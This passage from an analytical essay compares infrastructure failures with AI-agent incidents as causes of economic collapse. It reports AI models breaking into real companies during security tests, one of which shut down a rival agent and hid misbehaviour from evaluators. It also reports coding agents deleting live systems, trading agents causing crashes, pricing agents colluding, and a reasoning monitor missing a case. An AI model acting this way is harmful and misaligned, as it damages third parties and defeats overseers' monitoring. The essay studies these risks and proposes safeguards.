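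If the strikes disabled the banks, losing a few buildings was enough to interrupt an essential service across a country. If the banks failed for other reasons, or the exchanges closed as a precaution, the strikes are an example of a long-lasting failure, but not of one that spread widely.

Ordinary backup plans are also poorly suited to attacks. Cloud companies normally divide a region's data centres into separate groups, so that a fire or power cut in one does not stop the others. In a region with three equal groups, each running at 60% of capacity, two can take over the work of the third by running at 90%. But if an attacker disables two groups at once, the remaining one would need 180% of its capacity to do all the work.

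Customers could protect themselves by keeping spare capacity in another country. But this costs money, and some governments require banks to keep customer data within their borders. These rules protect privacy and national control, but they can leave a bank with no safe place to move its systems when a danger affects the whole country.

The economic cost of the data-centre damage would be hard to estimate separately, because the same war was disrupting trade, travel and energy exports. The collapses in output that the IMF forecast for Kuwait, Iraq and Qatar were mainly due to lost oil and gas exports.

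### The helium shortage that did not stop chip production

Helium comes mostly from natural gas, so the disruption of Qatar's gas industry also removed about 30% of the world's helium supply. Chip factories use helium to cool silicon wafers, among other things, because it conducts heat well and doesn't react with the materials on the wafer. For some steps, no other gas works as well.

By late 2026 there had been no general halt in chip production, although in March some forecasters had expected chipmakers to run out of helium within weeks. A halt would have made helium a clear example of a choke point, a cheap gas whose loss stopped a huge industry. Prices and inventories also affect sales, but AMD could hardly have more than doubled its data-centre sales if TSMC's factories, which make its AI processors, had been idle since spring.

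One reason for the gap between forecast and outcome is that a stockpile lasts much longer when only part of the supply is missing. If a factory has enough helium for S days of normal use, loses a fraction s of its supply and replaces a fraction r through other sellers or recycling, then

Days until it runs out = S ÷ (s − r)

Suppose a factory has 45 days of helium in stock when Qatar stops exporting. If it bought all its helium from Qatar and can't find another seller, the stock lasts 45 days. If it bought only 30% from Qatar, the stock lasts 150 days. If it can also replace two-thirds of that 30%, the stock lasts 450 days, and if it can replace all of it, the factory never runs out. A warning that helium will run out in "weeks" could therefore be right for the most exposed factory but greatly underestimate how long the industry could keep running.

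Companies can't stockpile liquid helium for years, however, because it slowly boils away even in insulated containers. Stocks mainly gave chipmakers time to find other suppliers.

They could also outbid almost any other buyer of helium. Suppose a wafer of advanced chips sells for $15,000 and takes $50 of helium to make. If the price of helium triples, the wafer costs $100 more to make, which is less than 1% of its selling price. A shop that sells party balloons can't absorb such an increase, and a university laboratory might have to postpone experiments.

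Suppose the world normally uses 100 units of helium, of which chipmakers take 20. After a 30% loss, 70 units remain. If every buyer took the same cut, chipmakers would get 14 units and might have to close production lines. If they paid enough to keep all 20, chip production would continue, but other users would have 50 units instead of 80, a loss of more than a third. Those users may include hospitals, which use helium to cool the magnets in MRI scanners.

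The United States, the largest helium producer, was another source that didn't depend on the Strait of Hormuz. American suppliers could not simply make up the whole loss, because helium is a by-product of natural gas and its supply depends on which gas fields are operating. But high prices could draw much of the American helium to the factories that needed it most, while stocks covered the delay.

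The helium shortage is therefore evidence against a simple version of the infrastructure case, in which losing a supplier with a large market share quickly stops everything downstream. Chip factories had no good substitute for helium, but other users could give up theirs. This would not work for the most advanced chips, because if TSMC's factories stopped, there would be very few chips to redirect, however much buyers bid.

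### When several failures coincide

The four events differ most in how long they lasted and where help came from.

| Event | How it spread | How long it lasted | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | One update reached millions of computers | Days for many machines | Most computers did not run CrowdStrike's software |
| Microsoft 365 | Working servers took on failed servers' traffic | Nearly 24 hours | Telephones, paper records and a second gateway |
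| Amazon's Gulf sites | Through customers of the damaged sites; wider effects disputed | Some sites still offline after six months | Copies and capacity elsewhere, for customers that had them |
| Helium | Through the world market | Months | Stocks, higher bids and American supply |

These events support the claim that infrastructure failures can spread quickly and widely. A defect in one company's gateway disrupted hospitals and courts in dozens of countries within a day. Some failures also last for months. But the failure that most clearly spread worldwide ended within about a day, and the effects of the longest one beyond the damaged sites are much less certain. None of these events caused a large, lasting fall in the supply of essential goods across an economy.

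In each case, people relied on something the failure had not reached. British police forces that had trouble with email and online reporting asked people with urgent concerns to telephone. Hospitals could use paper because some staff still knew how. If the telephone network had failed on the same day, or hospitals had stopped training staff to work on paper, the software defect would have done more harm.

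Two failures overlapped on 13 November, when the Federal Aviation Administration halted flights across the United States while many people still had no email. Anderson's firm put the cost of the halt at $1.9 billion and the combined American losses from the two events at $6.1 billion, according to CBS News.

Adding the two losses together leaves out any harm that came from one failure making the other worse. A stranded passenger is worse off if they can't read the airline's email about a new flight, and an airline may take longer to recover if its staff have lost their calendars. This extra harm was probably small over one day, but it would be larger if both failures lasted for weeks, because each would use up the staff, savings and spare equipment needed to deal with the other.

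The same war caused both the strikes and the helium shortage. It damaged data centres and threatened the supply of chips needed to replace their equipment. The argument that infrastructure failure could cause a collapse is strongest for this combination. The damage in 2026 was limited because chip factories found enough helium to keep running.

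## What AI agents have done so far in real and simulated economies

AI agents have also caused incidents of their own, though smaller ones than the infrastructure failures of 2026. Most have little in common with the behaviour that Christiano and others fear, such as gathering resources, hiding actions and resisting correction. The least alarming involve coding agents that damaged their users' systems.

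### A coding agent at Amazon

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services failed for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and Kiro determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage mainly affected China, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It says the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions: Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. It also says no customer asked about the outage. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an Amazon AI tool, but Amazon calls that report "entirely false".

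The two sides disagree more about how to describe the December outage than about what happened. Kiro had the same permissions as a human operator, and nobody had to approve its changes, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Since the outage, Amazon has required a second person's review for access to live systems. Excessive permissions were therefore at least partly to blame.

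Amazon adds that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or with a person typing commands. This explains how Kiro was able to delete the system, but not why it chose to. Deleting and rebuilding a system makes sense for a test copy but is a poor way to repair one that customers are using. The choice was mildly misaligned if Kiro's training had rewarded it for finishing tasks regardless of the effect on users, but not if an engineer had told it that the system was disposable. Outsiders can't tell whether it was misaligned because the published accounts don't include Kiro's instructions.

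More outages followed at Amazon. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reported that internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that somebody deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that an engineering team's error caused that one. The deletion may have corrected a mistake or avoided embarrassment, but a company that sells AI tools has an interest in how it labels its outages, so counts of AI-caused failures are probably unreliable.

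The Loss of Control Playbook describes a coding agent that deleted a company's database. This is a clearer case of misalignment, because the agent acted against instructions. But the agent also had permission to delete live data, and it would have done no harm if it could only have proposed the deletion.

### Break-ins during security tests

In 2026 several AI companies found that their models had broken into real organisations' systems while taking hacking tests. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents in July and a fourth in September. In each test, a model had to find a piece of hidden information on a fictional company's computer. The model was told that it had no internet access, but an outside firm's test environment was misconfigured and left it connected. As is normal for these tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its public products.

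Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the model's fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it worked out that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and couldn't.

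Anthropic at first described the July cases as closer to operational failures. According to a critic quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it also wrote to Congress that they were mainly the result of the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later retreated from this claim. In its assessment of 9 September 2026, Anthropic concluded instead that the models had reasoned in a biased way, dismissing evidence that their surroundings were real, and had been reckless, meaning willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

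Much of the evidence comes from rerunning the models from partway through the incidents with different clues in front of them. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but they had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when given unambiguous proof that the internet was real. Opus 4.7 responded much better. It had already accepted that its target was real, and clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it far less likely to go ahead. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it carried on attacking in most reruns.

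The rough test for misalignment is whether a system would do the same thing again with nothing broken, and Mythos 5 does badly on it. In a simulated version of its test, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. But the real incidents also required the open connection, and Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated.

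| Incident | Fault in the AI system | Fault in what surrounded it |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro at Amazon | Unclear from public accounts | Excessive permissions and no compulsory review |
| Coding agent and company database | Acted against instructions | Permission to delete live data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Biased reasoning and recklessness | Open internet connection, safeguards off |
| Anthropic's research model | Biased reasoning, though it eventually stopped | Open internet connection, safeguards off |
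| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recklessness about whether it had authorisation | Open internet connection, safeguards off |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Not yet assessed in depth | Open internet connection, safeguards off |

No one has blamed any of these cases on an ordinary software bug in the model itself. The four security incidents also do not look much like attempted takeovers. Anthropic found that in each one, a single copy of a model was doing the task it had been given and did not try to coordinate with other copies or conceal its actions.

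Those findings cover only the four incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), they exclude a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on an internet connection that the testers had deliberately given it. The findings also do not show that Mythos 5 never conceals anything. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that in a controlled experiment where several Claude agents competed in one workspace, Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent and hid some of its own bad behaviour from the evaluation.

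Anthropic checked whether its monitoring systems would have caught the three July cases. Its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but a newer type that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to the same conclusion. A model's mistaken belief can therefore undermine AI supervision even when the model isn't trying to deceive anyone.

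Other developers have had similar incidents. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed that Gemini had done the same at three companies, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Including OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, several leading developers had such incidents in one year, so one company's training methods can't easily explain them, though the companies may also have made similar mistakes in isolating their tests.

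### The 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered within the hour. Regulators traced the start to a fund that used a program to sell a large number of futures contracts, which are bets on the whole market. The program matched its selling to recent trading volume and ignored the price. Fast trading firms bought the contracts and sold them on to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Many other firms stopped trading because prices looked wrong.

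Each of these rules made sense to the firm that used it. Tying sales to volume is a standard way to avoid swamping a market, and a firm that can't trust its data has good reason to pause. The crash came from the way the rules interacted. None of the programs understood news or made plans.

### How trading agents crashed a simulated market

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 15 published designs for trading agents built on large language models. None described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to respond, which takes about four minutes in one popular design. Seven designs came with code, but none of that code enforced limits on losses or holding sizes independently of the model. Such agents are already in use at the brokerage Robinhood, which reported more than 150,000 accounts traded by AI agents by September 2026.

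Wang and Saxena first tested how three models would trade. They gave each model 108 market snapshots, three times each, along with a holding of 300 shares. Half the snapshots included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for its accounting. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they almost always sold all their shares.

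The models were also given hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three sold their whole holding in response to the fake press release that cost the company Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. Gemini sold only 28% of the time in response to a 2013 message from a hacked news account that named Barack Obama, but 96% of the time when "the President" replaced his name. It had apparently memorized the hoax rather than identified the message as false from its content, and memorization would not help with a new hoax.

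The researchers then put up to 800 agents with these habits into a simulated market for a single stock worth $100 a share. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100, and they bought faster the further it fell. The table gives the deepest fall in price, averaged over 50 runs with 400 agents. In the last column, the agents have two controls outside the model: a rule that freezes orders after a sudden fall and a hard limit on losses.

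| Shock | No agents | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek | DeepSeek with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.5% | 9.6% | 1.1% |
| Moderate sell-off | 2.6% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| Crash the size of 2010's | 9.2% | 9.2% | 10.8% | 17.3% | 9.2% |

Luna ignored price changes when there was no news, so it could start a crash but not deepen one. DeepSeek often sold when prices fell and it was already losing money, so it both started and deepened crashes.

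Flash crashes, which Wang and Saxena defined as falls of at least 5%, became more common as the number of agents increased. After the false headline, they happened in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200 and 100% with 300.

It is odd that 200 agents could do this, because they held only 60,000 shares between them. In the moderate sell-off, the same market absorbed sales of 120,000 shares with a fall of just 2.6%. The other traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100, so steady selling pushes the price down until

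Fall in dollars = shares sold per second ÷ 80

The moderate sell-off ran for ten minutes at 200 shares a second, which gives a price fall of $2.50. About 187 of the 200 agents saw the headline and sold 56,000 shares in four minutes, or 233 a second, which gives a fall of about $2.90. This second sell-off involved fewer shares but was faster, so the price fell slightly more.

The rest of the fall happened because each agent sold all 300 shares at once. In this market, as in 2010, each sale moved the price further once prices became volatile. When agents split their sales into four smaller orders, 200 agents no longer caused a crash in any run, but 400 still caused one every time.

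### Why sensible agents sell together

Selling on a doubtful rumour is reasonable for an investor acting alone. In the calm simulated market, selling 300 shares lowers the price by about 12 cents. Suppose a $100 share would lose 8% of its value if the accounting report were true. Selling is then worthwhile if the report has more than a 1.5% chance of being true, because the expected loss from holding is more than 12 cents a share. Few people could be 98.5% sure that such a report was false. But when 400 agents decided to sell within four minutes, their owners lost 5.2% on average compared with holding.

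Most of these agents' owners would be happy with an agent that sold on bad news, so it is hard to call any single agent misaligned. No infrastructure failed either. The crash was a correlated failure, caused by the agents' shared habit of selling on bad news. It fits Perrow's account of accidents better than it fits an explanation based on fragile infrastructure or misaligned AI.

Using different models helped less than one might hope. With all three mixed together, 200 agents still crashed the market in 92% of runs. Other research points the same way. In work that Wang and Saxena review, Ross and colleagues found that AI traders who read the same misleading commentary mispriced shares together, and that more capable models behaved more alike. Another study found that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. If the forecasters were all equally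 correlated with each other, the usual formula is

Independent equivalents = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × correlation]

If ten forecasters are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, the correlation between their errors is about 0.68. At that correlation, a thousand forecasters would be equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, so adding more would do almost nothing to cancel out their errors.

Giving each agent its own trading schedule, with intervals of one to ten minutes, helped more. Only 13% of runs with 400 agents crashed, but 97% of runs with 600 agents did. Faster agents made price shocks worse. In the 2010-sized crash, the fall deepened to 35.9% when DeepSeek agents made decisions every minute instead of every four.

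Some familiar protections failed. In 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, a simulated version of the trading pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks never started after the headline, because the price fell gradually enough to stay within the permitted band. Stop-loss orders, which sell automatically after a set loss, turned 400 of 450 shocks into a fall of more than half, because each round of sales triggered the next. A limit that made an agent stop trading worked far better than one that made it sell.

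In the simulation, the other traders know that the share is worth $100 and always have the money and willingness to buy it when the price falls. Real buyers might hesitate, which would make a crash worse, but human owners might also override their agents, which would make it milder. The simulated market was about as deep as that of a thinly traded stock, though Wang and Saxena estimate that about 1,500 agents could crash a market five times deeper. That is about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, but they would all have to trade the same share based on one model's decisions.

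A share price that recovers in minutes does little harm to the supply of essential goods. The same pattern would do more harm in a food market. If hundreds of wholesalers' agents read one false report of a flour shortage and each ordered a month's extra stock, the first few could empty the warehouses. Bakeries would then run short for days, until someone found the flour and moved it.

### Pricing agents that keep prices high

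Agents can also harm customers by cooperating to keep prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had AI agents set prices in simulated markets with only a few sellers. Nobody told the agents to collude, but they quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. Small, innocent-looking changes in the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high prices went. The researchers found similar behaviour in auctions.

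*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which simpler programs that learn by trial and error set high prices. Because Fish and colleagues used language models, they could also look for the agents' reasons, and they found that the agents were partly trying to avoid a price war.

An invented example shows how pricing agents can keep prices high without an agreement. Two shops each make $100 a day at a high price and $60 a day at a competitive one. A shop that undercuts its rival makes $150 on the first day, but then the rival matches the cut and both make $60 a day. Over 30 days, keeping the price high earns $3,000 and undercutting earns $1,890. An agent that maximizes long-run profit and predicts that its rival will respond will keep its price high. If the rival's agent works the same way, customers pay more indefinitely, and there is no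 agreement for a regulator to find.

Agents can also divide up products instead of fixing prices, as they did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024). The paper used a classic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the total supply determines the price. In the simplest textbook version, with a straight-line demand curve, two identical competing firms together produce two-thirds of the fully competitive amount, and a monopolist produces half. If each firm made only one of two products, the supply of each product would therefore fall by a quarter.

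Sellers could cause a lasting fall in supply, which is part of the definition of a collapse, without any breakdown. But they would stop cutting supply at the level that suits them, because they lose money if customers disappear. If sellers of food, power and medicine all cut supply, poorer households could suffer badly, though most essential goods would still reach most people.

Whether this is misalignment depends on what the agent's owner wanted. A shopkeeper who asked for more profit might be pleased, unless they had assumed the agent would obey competition law. A clearer case comes from one of Anthropic's own tests, a simulated business in which Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing after earlier describing the practice as unethical. This is a mild example of the biased reasoning that Anthropic later found in the break-ins.

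### METR's review of the risk

ITmedia reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned behaviour by its models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, in part, that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published a review of that part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were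 one.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their review, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication but removed nothing.

Their reasoning matters as much as their verdict because it affects whether the verdict would apply to more capable models. If good training made a model safe, a more capable model with the same training might be safe too, but if the model is safe because it can't do enough damage, that reason for confidence weakens as it improves. Anthropic's report lists the possibility that the relevant abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow.

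### Small harm so far, and why that is weak evidence

So far, infrastructure failures have done far more economic damage than misbehaving agents. The Microsoft 365 outage alone cost an estimated $7 billion. No published account of the agent incidents above suggests losses near $1.4 billion, the threshold at which the Loss of Control Playbook classes an event as more than a deviation. The break-ins affected a handful of organisations, and Kiro's outage took down a tool for reading bills.

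But past losses are a poor guide to harm that depends on the situation an agent is in. Anthropic first found its incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. The three incidents it reported in July involved six runs, according to TechSpot, or about one in 23,500. Yet when Anthropic recreated the kind of situation in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved, the model did something severely harmful about 80% of the time. The rate across all the runs was low mostly because models had rarely been in such a situation, and that could change quickly once businesses give agents more access and less supervision.

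Harm can also rise abruptly with the number of agents. In 50 hours of the simulated market, 100 DeepSeek agents produced one flash crash after the false headlines, while 200 agents produced 46.

The models are also changing fast. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Anthropic had finished training newer internal models by October, so METR's judgement about July was already somewhat out of date when METR published it.

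In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR looked at the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. It again judged that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

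More capable models might also behave better. The fall from 80% to 30% in the simulated break-in is a real improvement if it carries over to real systems, though Anthropic is cautious about that because the newer models' output identified the scenario as a simulation. Even if the chance of an incident falls by a factor of 2.7, as it did here, expected harm rises if the average incident does more than 2.7 times as much damage. An agent that runs a food wholesaler's ordering could easily do that much more damage than one that deletes a billing tool.

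## How to divide responsibility between two interacting causes

Claude Mythos 5's break-in at a security company probably needed both a reckless model and an open internet connection. Anyone who blames only one needs a reason for leaving out the other. Investigators would have the same problem on a much larger scale after a collapse.

### What counts as a cause

The usual test counts a factor as a cause of the collapse if the collapse would not have happened without it. David Hume stated a version of this test in 1748, and the philosopher David Lewis built a theory on it in 1973, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001). Few things in an economy are certain enough for this test, so it helps that Lewis later extended it to probabilities. In that version, a factor is also a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without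 it.

Several factors can pass this test at once, as the flood, the agents' hoarding and the dismissal of the planners all do in the invented collapse of the food wholesalers. Epidemiologists are used to this. *Educational note*, a guide to types of causes, describes Kenneth Rothman's 1976 model, in which a disease occurs when several component causes combine, and the combination can differ between patients.

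The simple test can also miss a real cause. Suppose a flood destroys a data centre's records an hour before a misaligned agent would have wiped them. Without the flood, the records would still have been lost, so the flood fails the test even though it destroyed them. Lewis's solution was to trace the chain of events that actually led to the result. After a collapse, investigators would need reliable logs to do that, and some of those might be in the systems that failed.

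### Shares that add up to 170%

Now suppose that an economy has a 10% chance each year of a serious infrastructure failure and a 10% chance of serious misbehaviour by AI agents, and that the two are independent. Either one alone leads to collapse 1% of the time, but both together lead to collapse 50% of the time. Only infrastructure fails in 9% of years, only agents misbehave in another 9%, and both happen in 1%, so

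Yearly risk of collapse = (9% × 1%) + (9% × 1%) + (1% × 50%) = 0.68%

Without infrastructure failures, the risk would fall by 85%, to 10% × 1%, or 0.1%. Removing agent misbehaviour would also cut it by 85%. One person could therefore truthfully attribute 85% of the risk to infrastructure while another attributed 85% to misaligned AI. The shares add up to about 170% because most of the risk comes from years in which infrastructure fails and agents misbehave, and removing either cause would prevent those collapses.

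| Chance of collapse when both happen | How often both happen | Yearly risk | Cut from removing either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% of years | 0.20% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% of years | 0.28% | 64% |
| 50% | 1% of years | 0.68% | 85% |
| 50% | 5% of years | 2.6% | 96% |

In the first row, the danger of the two failures together equals the sum of their separate dangers. Each then accounts for half the risk, and the shares add up to 100%. In the last row, each failure is as common as in the row above, but the two coincide more often, which makes the risk almost four times as high. A war could make them coincide more often, and so could an agent that waited for an outage before acting.

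Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, points out that when public health researchers calculate the share of a disease attributable to each cause separately, the shares usually add up to more than 100%, because a heart attack attributable to high blood pressure may also be attributable to high cholesterol. Defining exposure too broadly can also inflate a cause's share. If everyone over 15 counted as "exposed", one could attribute 100% of breast cancer to age. Similarly, one could attribute every collapse of an AI-dependent economy to dependence on AI, but this would not help anyone decide what to fix.

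### Rules for splitting the blame

Philosophers disagree about whether one thing can be more of a cause than another. Demirtas (2022) argues in *Causation comes in degrees* that it can, while others consider the idea an illusion. Even if Demirtas is right, someone still has to choose a rule for dividing the part of the effect that two causes produce together.

*Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to divide responsibility in cases such as lung cancer in a worker who smoked and breathed asbestos. In its data, the risk of cancer was 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. Taken one at a time, smoking would account for 85% of the cancers among people with both exposures, and asbestos for 79%.

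Their rule gives a cause full responsibility if it alone made the difference, and splits responsibility equally if the cancer needed both causes or if either would have been enough. If R is the risk under each condition, the share for cause A is

Share of A = (R with both + R with A alone − R with B alone − R with neither) ÷ (2 × R with both)

Splitting joint effects equally assigns 51.8% of the responsibility to smoking, 45.6% to asbestos, and the remaining 2.7% to background risk. The same rule assigns 50% to each cause of a collapse in which infrastructure failed and AI agents misbehaved. If infrastructure failure alone led to collapse 5% of the time instead of 1%, its share would rise only to 54%. These shares depend mostly on the decision to split joint effects equally, and no evidence about the collapse could show that decision to be right.

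The formula also assumes that neither cause ever prevents the harm. This is reasonable for smoking and asbestos, but a power cut might stop a misaligned agent before it did any damage.

Another approach, the Shapley value from game theory, averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be counted. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends it over the simple counterfactual for measuring the impact of people who work together. In the worked example, infrastructure failure adds 0.1 percentage points of risk if it comes first and 0.58 if it comes second. The average is 0.34, half of the total. With two causes, Luo and colleagues' formula is the same calculation, so its matching result is not extra evidence for an equal split.

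*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. These degrees don't have to add up to 1. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree of responsibility is one-sixth. If an economic collapse needed both failures, each has a degree of 1, but if either would have been enough, each has a degree of one-half.

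Blame is separate from each cause's share of the harm, because it depends on what people knew or should have known. A wholesaler that dismissed its planners after a warning about hoarding agents would be more to blame than one that had no warning, even if the dismissals did equal harm. Courts can also assign responsibility out of proportion to a cause's contribution. In a 2011 British case that Luo and colleagues describe, workplace asbestos had raised a claimant's cancer risk by only about 18% over background exposure, but the Supreme Court assigned full responsibility to the workplace.

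### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Help Net Security, *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea*, 2026), but North Korea denies the accusation.

The theft was the last step of a campaign that began in June, as The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports. An engineer downloaded a tampered program while trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who else was on the team. In September they lured another engineer into a fake job interview whose coding assignment infected a work computer. On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' devices,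 and found that one had permission to deploy software. Nine days later they used that permission to launch the theft. They were still removing money nearly four hours after the theft began, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026).

The theft would not have happened without the hackers, but it might have happened without the AI tool. They had already got into two computers without it and might have reached the others another way. Security executive Ori Segal considers the tool the new element in the attack but notes that the other steps needed no language model, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*. One of those steps exploited overly broad permission to deploy software, and narrower permissions would at least have closed the route the hackers took.

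Neither of the two main explanations fits the theft. Nothing published suggests that the AI tool was pursuing a goal of its own. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* refers to a flaw in the tool, which sounds more like a security weakness than misalignment. The theft also did not start with a loss of power, chips or data centres. Binance suspended withdrawals for about three days in response to the theft.

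Human misuse needs its own category. Sienicki and Sienicki separate it from misalignment because a misused system may accurately carry out a harmful purpose. Better goals might not help a system that can't tell a hijacked account from a real employee. They add that the two can occur together, for example if hackers took over an agent that was already hiding its mistakes.

First reports can also misclassify an event. The day after the theft, experts quoted in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) saw no sign that AI had played a part. Binance described the role of its AI tool four days later. If investigators of a collapse needed weeks to find a similar detail, governments would have to choose their first response without it.

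### A register of what a firm depends on

A firm can prepare for the loss of an AI system without knowing what would cause it. British financial firms already have to identify their important services, decide how much disruption each could tolerate and show that they could stay within that limit. *The AI Resilience Gap* extends this duty to AI. A firm would list every AI component behind each important service, including those in software it has bought. It would then grade each component by how much the service needs it and how easily the firm could manage without it.

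| Grade | If the AI component is lost | For a food wholesaler's ordering agent |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutable | The firm can change to another model or provider in reasonable time | A second developer's model can take over |
| Degradable | The firm can use a slower or simpler method within its limit | Planners place the orders by hand |
| Irreducible | The firm has no workable alternative | The planners have gone and no other model can run the system |

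Irreducible components of critical services go in the top tier, which needs the board's attention and a plan for leaving the provider. A component's grade can get worse without any change to the AI. For example, a bank's customer-service assistant is degradable while the bank has a call centre that could handle the calls, but not after the bank has cut most of the call centre's staff. *The AI Resilience Gap* calls a fallback "fictional" if a firm has a written plan but lacks the people to carry it out, or if those people no longer practise. Park and colleagues' simulation of forgetting is another reason to insist on practice.

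The proposal also covers systems that stay online but give worse and worse answers. A firm would decide in advance how many errors it could accept before treating the system as failed. For example, a wholesaler could count the stock in a few warehouses every week and stop its agent if the records were wrong by more than 5%. This check would work equally well whether the errors came from a bug, a misaligned goal or a hacker.

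But the grades measure what a firm would lose without a component, not what harm the component could do. Binance could presumably have kept trading without its internal AI tool, so the tool might have been placed in the lowest tier, where light monitoring is enough. *The AI Resilience Gap* advises giving AI components narrow, short-lived permissions, but access doesn't affect the grade. A firm could add a column to its register listing the worst harm each component could do with its current access. Regulators would also have to combine the registers of many firms, because no single firm can see how many others rely on the same provider.

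### What each measure would prevent

Levine argues that a cause's share of a disease has practical meaning only if someone can name an intervention that would remove its effect. The same test is useful for an economic collapse, because people who disagree about whether fragile infrastructure or misaligned AI deserves 85% of the blame may still agree on which interventions to pay for.

| Measure | When infrastructure fails | When an agent misbehaves | When people hijack an agent |
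|---|---|---|---|
| Spare computing capacity | Takes over lost work | Gives operators somewhere to move work after a shutdown | Helps with recovery |
| Several suppliers | Helps if they don't share a factory, grid or cloud | Helps if their models differ | Gives attackers more accounts to try |
| Different models | Little effect | Fewer agents share a flaw | One trick may not fool them all |
| Tested manual fallback | Keeps essential work going | Keeps work going and makes a shutdown cheaper | Keeps work going |
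| Limits on permissions | Little effect | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Ability to switch systems off | No help, and a danger if someone uses it by mistake | Stops the harm once someone notices | Stops the harm once someone notices |

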